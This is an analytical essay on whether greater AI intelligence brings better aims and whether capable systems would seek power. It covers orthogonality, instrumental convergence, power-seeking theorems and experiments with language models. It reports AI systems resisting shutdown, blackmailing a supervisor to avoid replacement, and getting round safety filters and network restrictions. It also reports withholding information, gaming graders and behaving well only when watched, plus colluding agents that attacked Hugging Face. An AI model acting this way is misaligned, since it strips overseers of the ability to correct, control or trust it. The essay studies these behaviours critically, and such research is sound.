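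Scheffler's argument relies on a plausible guess about how people would react. It counts against successors who would not care about what we care about, but less clearly against ones who would. A composer might be content if conscious machines went on playing her music and loving it, though a woman who teaches her grandchildren Welsh probably wants there to be Welsh people.

Living people also have claims that do not depend on what might replace them. If a government wants to demolish a village to house twice as many people, all happier than the villagers, the villagers still own their homes. The case for leaving them alone is stronger when the newcomers do not exist yet, because nobody suffers if they never exist. So even if succession would be good, it would be wrong to kill people or take away their power against their will to bring it about. A succession that took centuries because people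 freely chose to have fewer children might wrong nobody, though we could still think it a terrible loss.

### Hendrycks on the AI companies

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and has advised the AI company xAI, argues that these views already have influence. He distinguishes two groups. Accelerationists think greater intelligence is fitter and will win, so we should let it. Utilitarians think the right action is the one that produces the most wellbeing, whoever has it, so a universe full of blissful machines might be worth more than we are. Hendrycks thinks the utilitarians are the greater danger because there are more of them and they sound compassionate.

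Some of Hendrycks's evidence is on record. He quotes Sutton and the entrepreneur Guillaume Verdon, who calls it counterproductive to stay "anchored to the human form" when trying to increase intelligence. An xAI employee, Michael Druggan, announced he had lost his job over posts about his "stance on AI philosophy". Hendrycks also lists ties between Anthropic and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, which he considers aligned with utilitarianism. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two of the movement's main organisations and now works at Anthropic. Amanda Askell, who leads work on the character of Anthropic's models, was married to William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders.

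Hendrycks also relies on estimates by the researcher Andrew Critch, who thinks about 5% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because AI will be fitter, and about 10% because it will be morally superior. These are one person's estimates and cover AI professionals in general, so they are weak evidence about the leaders Hendrycks is worried about. Hendrycks also counts the 10% as utilitarians, but people could think machines morally superior for other reasons, such as that they lie less.

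The rest of Hendrycks's argument is inference. He concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction, but he fears they would accept a risk of it. He suggests that if the public voted to keep humans in control, utilitarians might still release AI systems capable of taking over, to gain the wellbeing they think human control would prevent. He shows that some people find handing control to AI attractive in theory. Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian philosopher, wants to hand it to "philosophically reflective AIs". Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought has written that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover, although Hendrycks notes that Davidson was comparing AI with a single dictator, not with democracy. Neither example shows that anyone at an AI company plans to defy a vote, and a person's marriage is weak evidence of what they believe.

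Effective altruists can answer that they have spent years trying to prevent human extinction. They can add that utilitarians have their own reasons to want people in charge, since machines may feel nothing or may suffer, and a misaligned system would pursue its own goals rather than anyone's wellbeing. Dario Amodei, who is also named in the essay, made his call for a slower pace three days after the essay appeared. The call does not reveal his philosophy, but it is some evidence that he is not in a hurry to replace people.

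Hendrycks proposes that AI should follow his theory of Eigenism, which weights our concern for others by how closely we are connected to them. This protects humanity from machines, but it also seems to let people care less about foreigners. He also proposes that the government eventually block utilitarian "insider threats" within AI companies. It would be simpler to make sure that no employee can release a dangerous system alone, which would stop people whatever their philosophy.

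### A cost but not a reversal

If machines replaced everyone, people who value intelligence for what it does for humans would say that pursuing it had defeated its own purpose, because no humans would be left to benefit. Someone who holds the succession view can regret all those deaths and still disagree, because on that view the loss of humanity is an ordinary side effect, like a car's exhaust fumes.

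In the worked example, c is the share of intelligence that serves people. The succession view also counts intelligence that serves conscious machines, so c can stay high while people lose everything. Land goes further and values intelligence whatever it serves, so for him c is always 1 and there can never be too much intelligence.

Faggella cannot say that, because if the successors felt nothing, c would be zero by his own standard, and the pursuit of intelligence would have reversed for him as well. Moravec would face a similar problem if the pattern did not survive the move into the machine. Both therefore need someone who could notice and correct such a mistake, but after the handover only the machines would be in charge.

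## Does greater intelligence bring better aims?

Putting machines in charge would be less reckless if they became wiser as they became more intelligent. The political scientist Majid Rafizadeh writes in a newspaper column that the most intelligent people tend to be among the kindest, and he wonders whether a far greater intelligence would see cruelty and domination as self-defeating. But he says he is not using "intelligence" in the usual sense, and he associates it with seeing other people's points of view. People who do that are likely to be kind, so part of his answer comes from his definition. It is harder to say whether a greater ability to achieve goals also improves the goals. Kant and Aristotle both denied that it does.

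### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the standard statement of the view that greater intelligence need not bring better aims. He writes that almost any level of intelligence "could in principle be combined with more or less any final ...", so a superintelligence could devote itself to counting grains of sand. He pictures intelligence and goals as perpendicular axes, meaning that we cannot infer what an agent wants from how intelligent it is.

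Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still be superb at planning for what he cares about, for example by booking all his dental work for Tuesdays.

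Bostrom allows a few exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a system that strongly wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. He adds in a note that the thesis is about what is logically possible. It does not imply that developers could easily give a superintelligence any goal they liked, including respect for human beings.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* describes a stronger version, on which giving an agent a strange goal makes it no harder to build, beyond the difficulty of the goal itself. Suppose aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them. This shows that planning for a strange goal is easy for anyone with a reason to pursue it. But we would be making paperclips for the money, which leaves open how a machine might come to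 want them for their own sake.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for defending the claim about possibility and then arguing as if intelligence and motives were likely to be unrelated. The criticism is fair, because showing that something is possible does not show how likely it is. The possibility claim does establish that intelligence alone does not guarantee good aims. A machine's aims depend on how people train it.

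Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the thesis does not apply to language models, because they learn from human writing and so absorb human values along with human knowledge. He thinks they also need those values, because an agent that did not care about anything could not tell which of countless facts were relevant to a decision. He is right that a model trained on human writing is not a random pick from all possible minds. But an agent needs only some values to judge relevance, not necessarily good ones, since a burglar can do it too. Models could also absorb bad values from human writing, which contains plenty of advice on fraud.

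### Could a machine discover what is right?

The most ambitious argument against Bostrom is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is right and then do it. Peter Singer has compared reasoning to an escalator that can carry people further than they meant to go. A man who says it would be wrong to enslave him has to explain why it is not wrong to enslave others, and he may find that he can't. A machine that reasoned much better than we do might follow such arguments much further.

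The argument needs two premises:

- *Discovery*: there are moral truths, and a sufficiently intelligent agent would find them.
- *Motivation*: an agent that found them would want to act on them, and would want this more than anything that conflicts with it.

Many philosophers accept at least part of the discovery premise. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 62% of the philosophers who responded accepted or leaned towards moral realism, roughly the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. But discovering these truths might take more than intelligence. Bostrom suggests that an agent could be brilliant at planning and still lack the faculty it needs to understand moral truths fully.

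The motivation premise is harder to defend. David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. If he was right, a machine could know every moral truth without being motivated to act on it. The paper *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* defends Bostrom's thesis and treats it as a narrower claim related to Hume's view. But the thesis does not depend on Hume's view, because even if moral beliefs do motivate, a stronger desire could outweigh them.

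Some evidence comes from people who study ethics for a living. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust asked American professors about eating the meat of mammals. Among the ethicists, 60% rated eating it regularly as morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. The groups differed much less in their reported behavior, as 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with 45% of the non-philosophers.

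A defender could reply that this is weakness of will, which hungry animals have but a machine need not. Avoiding that weakness helps only if the machine already wants to do what is right, since a machine that never wavered from counting sand would avoid it too.

Even if both premises are true, people might not like the result. The machine might conclude, like the fair-minded aliens Bernard Williams imagined, that the world would be better without us.

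### Would a crude goal survive?

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 post on LessWrong, concedes that a highly intelligent machine could be devoted to making paperclips and that intelligence does not lead to human morality. But it argues, following Nick Land, that competition and self-reflection would get rid of such a crude goal. The machine would have to keep track of what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changed, and reject improvements to itself that threatened the goal. A rival that wanted greater capability for its own sake would have neither problem. On reflection, the paperclip maker would also notice that its goal was an accident of training. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* makes a similar argument, comparing an AI's given goal to a pencil balanced on its point, which something will eventually knock over.

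The burden seems small for a machine that could take over a planet. Bostrom also explains why reflection might leave a crude goal in place. An agent is more likely to achieve its goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to protect them. Learning that a goal was an accident of training would not remove that reason.

Bostrom does describe cases in which an agent would change its own goals. It might drop a part of its goal that took up a lot of storage and was unlikely ever to matter, which slightly supports the critics' view. It might also make keeping its promises a final goal, if others could verify the change and would then trust it enough to make deals. Greater intelligence could then lead to better aims, but only while the agent needed other people's cooperation and could not fake the change.

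The April post treats lock-in as the strongest objection to its argument. A machine with a crude goal might need to defeat its rivals only once, because none would be left to replace it. The post replies that even a machine with no rivals would have to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for unknown threats, so it would have to keep getting more intelligent. But a machine built to make paperclips could do all of that in order to make more paperclips.

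Some readers thought the post did not address Bostrom's thesis, which is about which minds are possible. Hardly anyone denies that competition favours some goals over others. Another reader doubted that competition favours intelligence, since ants do very well without much of it, and small programs that copy themselves quickly might beat a few brilliant ones.

The post offers little comfort either way, because its author accepts that the winners might not care whether we survive. Selection by people could help more. A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* suggests that if AI systems develop slowly and people delete the ones that misbehave, the survivors will tend to be friendly. People turned wolves into dogs in roughly this way. But an intelligent machine, unlike a wolf, might work out when it was being watched and behave well only then.

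### Are more intelligent people more cooperative or fair-minded?

The economists Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos tested whether more intelligent people cooperate more. They gave participants a test of abstract reasoning, separated the higher scorers from the lower scorers, and had the members of each group play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with one another. After every round there was a three-in-four chance of another. The two groups cooperated at similar rates at first. Cooperation among the higher scorers then rose until it was almost universal, while the lower scorers cooperated much less.

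The payoffs suggest why the higher scorers cooperated more. In each round, players earned 48 points each if both cooperated and 25 each if neither did, while someone who betrayed a cooperative partner earned 50. A game lasted four rounds on average, so steady cooperation was worth about 192 points. A player who betrayed a partner in the first round, and whose partner then defected in every later round, could expect about 50 + 3 × 25 = 125. When the researchers cut the chance of another round to one in two, those figures fell to 96 and 75, and the difference between the groups disappeared. If the higher scorers had simply been kinder, they should have gone on cooperating more. It seems more likely that they were better at seeing when cooperation was to their advantage.

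Dan Kahan and colleagues tested whether people who are good with numbers use that skill to protect their political opinions. They showed 1,111 Americans made-up results from a trial of a skin cream. Of the patients who used it, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The users did worse overall, since 75% of them improved, compared with 84% of the others, but someone who looked only at the 223 could conclude that the cream worked. People who were good with numbers were more likely to avoid this mistake.

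Kahan's team then presented such figures as evidence on whether banning concealed handguns reduces crime. People were more likely to get the right answer when it suited their politics. The gap was 25 percentage points among the less numerate and 45 among the most numerate, which suggested that skill with numbers makes people more partisan.

Later studies cast doubt on that conclusion. Emil Persson and colleagues did not confirm it in a preregistered replication, in which researchers commit to their analysis before seeing the data. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample chosen to represent Americans. So numerate people are probably no more biased than others, but they do not seem less biased either.

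### Do better reasoners cooperate more?

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. In one game, four players each choose to keep their points or put them into a common pot, which is doubled and split equally among all four. Each point a player contributes returns only half a point to them, but if everyone contributes, they all double their points. The table shows how often each model contributed in 100 one-round games.

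| Developer | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1) | 96 | 20 |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking) | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek (V3, R1) | 23 | 0 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, same model with extended thinking) | 99 | 93 |

Keeping the points is the selfish choice in a single round, so a model that reasons better may simply be better at finding it. But the reasoning models also did badly over ten rounds, with groups of four o1 models earning an average of 740 points, compared with 3,932 for groups of four GPT-4o models. Li and Shirado had told the models only that future interactions were uncertain, so o1 may have underestimated how much it could lose.

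Claude's results suggest that reasoning does not have to make a model selfish. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) also found that reasoning models free-ride on others' contributions, but *CoopEval* (2026) found that two models without reasoning failed to cooperate too.

In the largest follow-up, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), which company had trained a model predicted its cooperation better than its size, its generation or whether it was a reasoning model. The study tested 25 models on 38 games. The models were about equally good at coordinating and thinking strategically, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-round prisoner's dilemmas.

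Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across generations of OpenAI's models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's. The OpenAI figures exaggerate the decline because they end with a very small model; the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Still, the two companies' models moved so far in opposite directions that intelligence itself probably doesn't push models towards or away from cooperation.

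The last round of a ten-round game is especially informative because nobody can punish a betrayal afterwards. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth. Gemini seems to have cooperated earlier as a means to an end, much as the higher scorers did in Proto's experiment. Claude may value cooperation for itself, though Affonso notes that it may simply not have reasoned backwards from the end of the game.

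These rates also depend heavily on the set-up. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96 of Li and Shirado's 100 prisoner's dilemmas but 8.3% of the time in Affonso's games. In a public goods game in *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 4 Scout always cooperated when it saw no earlier rounds and about 70% of the time when it saw 80, while Llama 3.3 70B always cooperated in both cases. According to *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), reasoning models attend more to the other player's strategy and are better at distinguishing similar games. A model may therefore cooperate less because it has understood the game.

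### When helping costs nothing

One way round this problem is to test models when selfishness and cooperation don't conflict. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of a model tasks that required information held by the others. The copies lost nothing by sharing it, and the researchers told each one to maximise the whole group's revenue. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many tasks as perfect cooperation would have allowed, o3-mini 50%, and the more capable o3 only 17%.

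To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated half of the exchange. When software answered every request for information, o3 reached 95% of the maximum, so it could do the work. When software made the requests and o3 had to answer them, o3 reached 15%. The models' private reasoning also contained explicit decisions to withhold information, although a model's written reasoning may not determine its behaviour.

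Across the eight models in the study, the correlation between capability and performance was only 0.16. With so few models, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the study could have missed a strong relationship in either direction. Yadav and colleagues also measured capability by how highly users rated the models in a public chatbot comparison, which is a rough guide to intelligence.

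### Are newer models better behaved?

Many of the comparisons developers published of their own successive models in 2026 looked encouraging. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 called it the company's most aligned model to date on an automated audit of behaviour. It scored better than the earlier Opus 4.8, but also better than Mythos 5, which is more capable in some respects, such as exploiting software vulnerabilities. However, Opus 5 made up facts slightly more often than Opus 4.8 and sometimes gave confident answers when it was unsure.

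Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* quotes Anthropic as rating the risk from misalignment in Opus 5 "very low" but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic likewise rated that model's risk very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. A model can behave better and still be riskier, because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves.

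OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra reports a similar improvement, describing the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within the limits of what users have authorised. But in late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

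Even a steady improvement in alignment would not show that greater intelligence caused it, because developers work on each new model's behaviour as well as its abilities. OpenAI, for example, attributes Astra's better alignment to changes in its training. Developers may also read too much into their tests. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that some of Anthropic's reassuring conclusions about that model are more confident than the company's methods justify, though it does not claim that the model is unsafe.

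### Knowing, saying and doing

A model could know what is right, say that it would do it, and then do something else. Ethics exams test what a model knows, and hypothetical dilemmas test what it says it would do, but neither shows how it behaves when a rule gets in its way partway through a task. In Yadav's experiment, o3 withheld information despite clear instructions to help the group.

A developer could study whether intelligence itself improves conduct by training several models that differ in capability but have the same alignment training. Researchers would then observe each model doing ordinary work, with no sign that it was being tested, and other developers would repeat the experiment. If the more capable models reliably behaved better, and didn't just answer questions about ethics better, there would be good reason to expect greater intelligence to bring better aims.

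The hard part of testing a model's aims is hiding the test from the model. More capable models are probably better at recognising tests, so they could seem to improve only because they know they are being tested. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's written reasoning is also harder to monitor, which makes researchers less likely to notice when it has recognised a test.

Records of real use avoid some of this difficulty. Anthropic monitored internal use of Opus 5 and found that the model tried to get round safety filters or network restrictions, or more rarely to gain illegitimate access to a service, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. It did so to finish the user's task rather than to pursue a goal of its own. The rate was comparable to that of Mythos 5, so comparing the two models shows no sign of a link between capability and conduct. But they are close in ability and come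 from the same company, and monitoring may miss some misbehaviour.

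## Would highly capable systems seek power over people?

Opus 5 tried to get round a network restriction that was keeping it from finishing a task. A far more capable system could come into conflict with people for the same reason. People can switch a system off, change its goals or take away its computers, and any of these could keep it from finishing its task, whatever the task is. If such systems resisted, they would use more of their ability on things nobody asked for, and people would lose the simplest way to correct the problem.

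### Different goals, same means

Stephen Omohundro made this argument in 2008 with the example of a seemingly harmless chess-playing robot. If its only goal is to win, it has a reason to stay switched on, since it can't win otherwise, and to acquire more computers. Omohundro predicted that without special precautions it would resist shutdown, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources regardless of anyone's safety. He expected advanced systems in general to protect and improve themselves, keep their goals from changing, and gather resources. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) quotes his description of these drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

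Bostrom turned the idea into a general thesis in 2012, now known as instrumental convergence. Some things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He listed staying in operation, keeping the same final goal, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. A machine that only wants to count grains of sand has a use for all five. (Land used the same observation to argue about what is worth wanting, whereas Bostrom used it to predict behaviour.)

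Most items on this list are ways to gain or keep power. Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that an agent can do more with more resources or information, and can do nothing if it is destroyed.

### The power-seeking theorems

Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues (2021) tried to formalize the idea mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They treat the world as a set of states, each of which gives the agent some reward. The agent's goal is the list of these rewards, and it chooses the moves that earn the most reward over time.

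Suppose an agent cares about which final state it reaches and hardly at all about how soon it gets there. It can shut down, which leads to one final state, or continue and choose among three others. We know nothing about its goal, so we draw the four rewards independently from the same distribution. Each state is then equally likely to have the highest reward, and the agent can reach three of the four only by continuing, so continuing is best in three cases out of four. If continuing led to nine states instead of three, it would be best in nine cases out of ten.

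Turner and colleagues define the power of a position as the average value an agent can reach from it across possible goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes power as "the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals". If each state's reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the shutdown state is worth 0.5 on average and the best of the other three states is worth 0.75, so the agent has more power if it avoids shutdown.

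(The full formula is (1 − γ)/γ times the average of V − R. V is the most the agent can earn from a position onwards, R is the reward for being there now, and γ is a number below 1 that says how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. Subtracting R leaves only what the agent can still influence. The fraction stops the total from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient.)

The theorems do not require independent rewards. Any four different rewards, such as 1, 2, 5 and 10, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of them, and another state gets it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues count reassignments of this kind. They prove that if two options lead to separate parts of the world, and the first offers everything the second does once the states are relabelled, then at least as many reassignments favour the first option as the second.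 Fewer reassignments usually favour shutdown than the alternative, because shutdown leads to a single state that the agent never leaves.

Later theorems relaxed some of the assumptions. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result to agents that don't choose perfectly, and Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended it to goals that an agent might pick up in training.

This mathematics does not model people, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient agents would gather resources at the expense of others. Kovarik and colleagues explain why it would be hard to prove more. To test the argument that extreme optimisation ends in human extinction, a model would need people made of parts that the agent could take apart, and at least one feature that might let the agent get round restrictions, such as the ability to copy itself or tamper with the restrictions. A game with two buttons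 labelled "help" and "harm" would be too simple. But the model would also have to be simple enough for experts to find the agent's best strategy and prove that it is the best. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that these requirements may be extremely difficult to combine.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

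1. Power would help agents achieve most goals.
2. Many agents will pursue power.
3. Many agents will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control of its future.

Bostrom argued from the first claim to the second, but a catastrophe requires the third. Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An agent can have many goals, and seizing power to achieve one may ruin the others.

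The usual reply is that AI systems will be misaligned and so may lack such scruples. Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is likely. Developers sometimes reward the wrong thing. In one simulation, an agent lost points for every dry tomato plant it could see, so it put a bucket over its head. Agents can also learn the wrong goal even when the rewards are correct. One agent learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were later plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. But misalignment can also be minor, as in a system that slightly overvalues green tea. A catastrophe would require a system that cares very little about people losing control, or one that values something else enough to outweigh that loss.

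Thorstad doubts that developers will produce such a system by accident, because language models understand what people mean. Stuart Russell had imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to speed up the trials. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, its answer was no, and it gave the right reasons. This is good evidence that the model understands the request, but only weak evidence of how it would act in the middle of a difficult task.

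His objections to the theorems are stronger. In a case he calls Dreamland, a designer puts nine harmless states behind shutdown, such as nine ways of counting sheep, and lets the agent move between them but never leave. There are now 12 final states, and the same counting makes shutdown best in nine of the 12 cases. The power of shutdown rises to 0.9, while the power of continuing stays at 0.75. If the counting is a good guide to behaviour, we can make agents accept shutdown by adding harmless states behind it. If that seems too easy, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

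A defender could reply that the nine dreams are really one outcome, because an agent that wants to make paperclips doesn't care which sheep it counts in a dream. That would restore the original figure of three in four. The reply is sensible, but it assumes that the agent cares about the outside world and not about its dreams, and the theorems were supposed to work without our knowing what the agent wants.

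We also can't learn which goals training produces by counting relabelled goals. Thorstad values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swap the two numbers, he would rather rob her. If we add eight worse crimes to the list and shuffle the values, nine out of ten reassignments make a crime his favourite option. That doesn't mean he had a 90% chance of becoming a criminal, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random, just as developers don't assign a model's goals at random.

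Krakovna and Kramar try to account for training, but they assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that would have made it behave perfectly in training, however bizarrely that goal would make it behave in new situations. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) replies that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never encountered one.

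So three in four is not a forecast of how often trained agents would seek power. The true figure could be much lower. It could also be higher if agents earn more reward by pushing past obstacles, because training reinforces whatever earns reward.

### What can be said without knowing the goal

Dmitri Gallow asked how a perfectly rational agent with random desires would choose. He found that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, keep its desires the same, or give it more options later. He found no such tendency towards survival. Keeping options open also doesn't obviously mean getting rid of people, because an agent that did so would have fewer others to interact with.

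Tarsney is more sympathetic to convergence. He says that an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. He then considers four meanings of "wider" and works out how an agent with random goals would choose between two positions.

| A gives more power than B because | An agent with random goals picks A |
|---|---|
| A offers everything B does, and more | More often than B |
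| A extends what B offers in every direction | Practically always |
| After relabelling the outcomes, A offers everything B does, and more | At least as often as B |
| After relabelling the outcomes, A extends what B offers in every direction | More often than B |

Money comes close to the second kind of power because it raises the chance of success at almost anything. Staying alive usually gives an agent at least the first kind, since a surviving agent can still choose to do nothing.

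Most real choices involve a trade-off, though, and we may not be able to tell which option gives more power under any of the four meanings. Suppose a lottery will send a traveller to one of four towns. One ticket lets her strike a town off the list, leaving a one-in-three chance of each of the others. Another lets her raise one town's chance to one in two, leaving one in six for each of the rest. If she dislikes one town and would be equally happy in the other three, the first ticket is better for her, because it guarantees a good result, while the second gives her a five-in-six chance of one. If she would be happy in just one town, the second ticket is better, because it gives her a one-in-two chance of going there instead of one in three. We can't say which ticket gives her more power until we know what she wants. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible situations avoids this problem.

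He finds an exception when the power available is absolute or close to it. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, so no rational agent could do better by its own standards. Almost-absolute power is almost as attractive. Convergence therefore predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful have rivals who can stop them.

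Whether an agent has reason to seize power still depends on its odds of success. If success would bring the agent's best outcome, scored as 1, and failure its worst, scored as 0, the attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success is higher than the score the agent can expect without trying. An agent that expects 0.9 under human control needs better than a 90% chance, while one that expects 0.2 needs only a little over 20%. Agents that get most of what they want under human control therefore have less reason to try.

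Tarsney also warns that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept whatever anyone suggested, each has absolute power over the toppings. One agent's power comes at another's expense when they want different things and neither will give way. Tarsney also does not claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals.

### An argument that does not count goals

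Defenders can concede most of this and still worry. If nobody can tell which goals a system has before releasing it, nobody can be confident that it won't seek power. Tarsney says that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. Thorstad would answer that nobody has yet given a good argument for putting the chance at 50%.

Clark offers a defence that doesn't depend on how many goals are better served by gaining power. Suppose an agent is certain that it has the right goal and is pursuing it well. There is a 10% chance that people will interfere, and interference would halve what it could achieve. So it expects a 5% loss from human oversight. The figures are illustrative, but the agent would expect some loss for any goal that interference would set back. It therefore has a reason to make interference less likely, and will do so if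 this takes few enough resources.

Clark argues that a kind goal would not remove this reason to seek power. An agent whose goal is for people to flourish can't achieve it by killing them, but it could flatter the few who are able to overrule it, or make itself so useful that they never dare to. If 1,000 of the world's eight billion people can switch it off, their welfare is one eight-millionth of the total it aims to promote, so even treating all of them badly would barely reduce that total. Everyone else might live well, but people would be in charge in name only.

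This is a better argument than the counting one because it identifies what the conflict is about. Clark acknowledges that it applies only to agents that don't expect their overseers to be right about anything the agents have missed. An agent that does expect this has a reason to keep the off switch working, because its overseers might use it to prevent a mistake the agent hadn't noticed. It is an open question how many AI systems would be so confident in their own judgment.

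Thorstad makes the same objection to a theorem by Elliott Thornley, which is roughly that an agent will try to prevent shutdown whenever it expects to do better by carrying on. Thorstad replies that being asked to stop can change what an agent expects. For example, his dog wants to eat things it finds on walks but drops them when told to. Likewise, an agent that cares about people should take an urgent request to stop as a sign that something has gone badly wrong. This reply works only if the agent cares about people, or at least about what they ask of it.

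Thornley's own remedy is to train agents not to care how long they run. Thorstad objects that this makes them less useful. In one small game, an agent can delay its shutdown from the second move to the fifth to collect more coins. An ordinary agent delays, but one trained Thornley's way does so only half the time, no matter how many coins it gives up. Developers might accept that loss to prevent a catastrophe, but competition would give them a reason not to.

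### Do today's models resist shutdown?

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model saw a notice that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

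However, the researchers had told the models to solve the problems without telling them to allow the shutdown. When the researchers added that instruction, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2% when they told it that allowing shutdown took priority over all other instructions.

Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, then made the request clearer still. Resistance disappeared in all three models they tested when they explained how to comply. It also disappeared when they said the reason for the shutdown was that the model would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. This last result is the most informative, because a drive to survive should have increased resistance.

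A different test produced more alarming behaviour. Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's emails, which revealed that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Lynch's team had designed the scenario so that blackmail was one of the few ways to avoid the shutdown, and the model might just have been continuing a story like the thrillers in its training data. But it blackmailed the supervisor in 55% of the runs where it said it believed the situation was real, and in under 7% of those where it said it was a test. A model that was only continuing a story should not have blackmailed him more often when it thought the situation was real, although what a model says it believes may not be what guides its behaviour.

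### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its agents could break into software. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI and two independent groups published their findings in August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most useful account of the agents' motives. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, wrote it with a colleague from Redwood Research.

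The trouble began with impossible tasks. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of its targets cannot be broken into in the intended way, although they had not meant to include any such targets. Many agents given these tasks started looking for a way to fool the program that marked their work. They thought Hugging Face's systems might contain clues about how that program worked, and METR concludes that this was their main motive, more than stealing the answers. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but wrongly believed the program would check how they had got them. OpenAI had no such check, so they could have cheated successfully days earlier.

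This resembles what Omohundro predicted for the chess robot. The agents were trying to get a pass mark, a goal about as harmless as winning at chess, and in pursuing it they acquired passwords, computers and hundreds of allies. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. If power includes access and resources, the incident is evidence for Thorstad's second claim.

It is much weaker evidence for his third claim, because METR describes no attempt to gain control over people. The agents did not put their own survival first, either. Some volunteered for experiments that could wreck their own runs because the results would help the others. The agent that had handed out so many assignments apparently lost interest in Hugging Face when the attack revealed nothing useful about the test, although its run ended soon afterwards. When Hugging Face cut off access, some of the remaining agents waited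 or reported the loss to the others.

The incident counts against Thorstad's trust in moral understanding. METR found that the agents realised the attack was out of bounds and unethical, but joined in because they thought it would be useful and were inclined to help their peers. Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for some hours before the attack, over 90% took part. The LessWrong post of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, mentions one agent that recognised the attack as malicious and refused.

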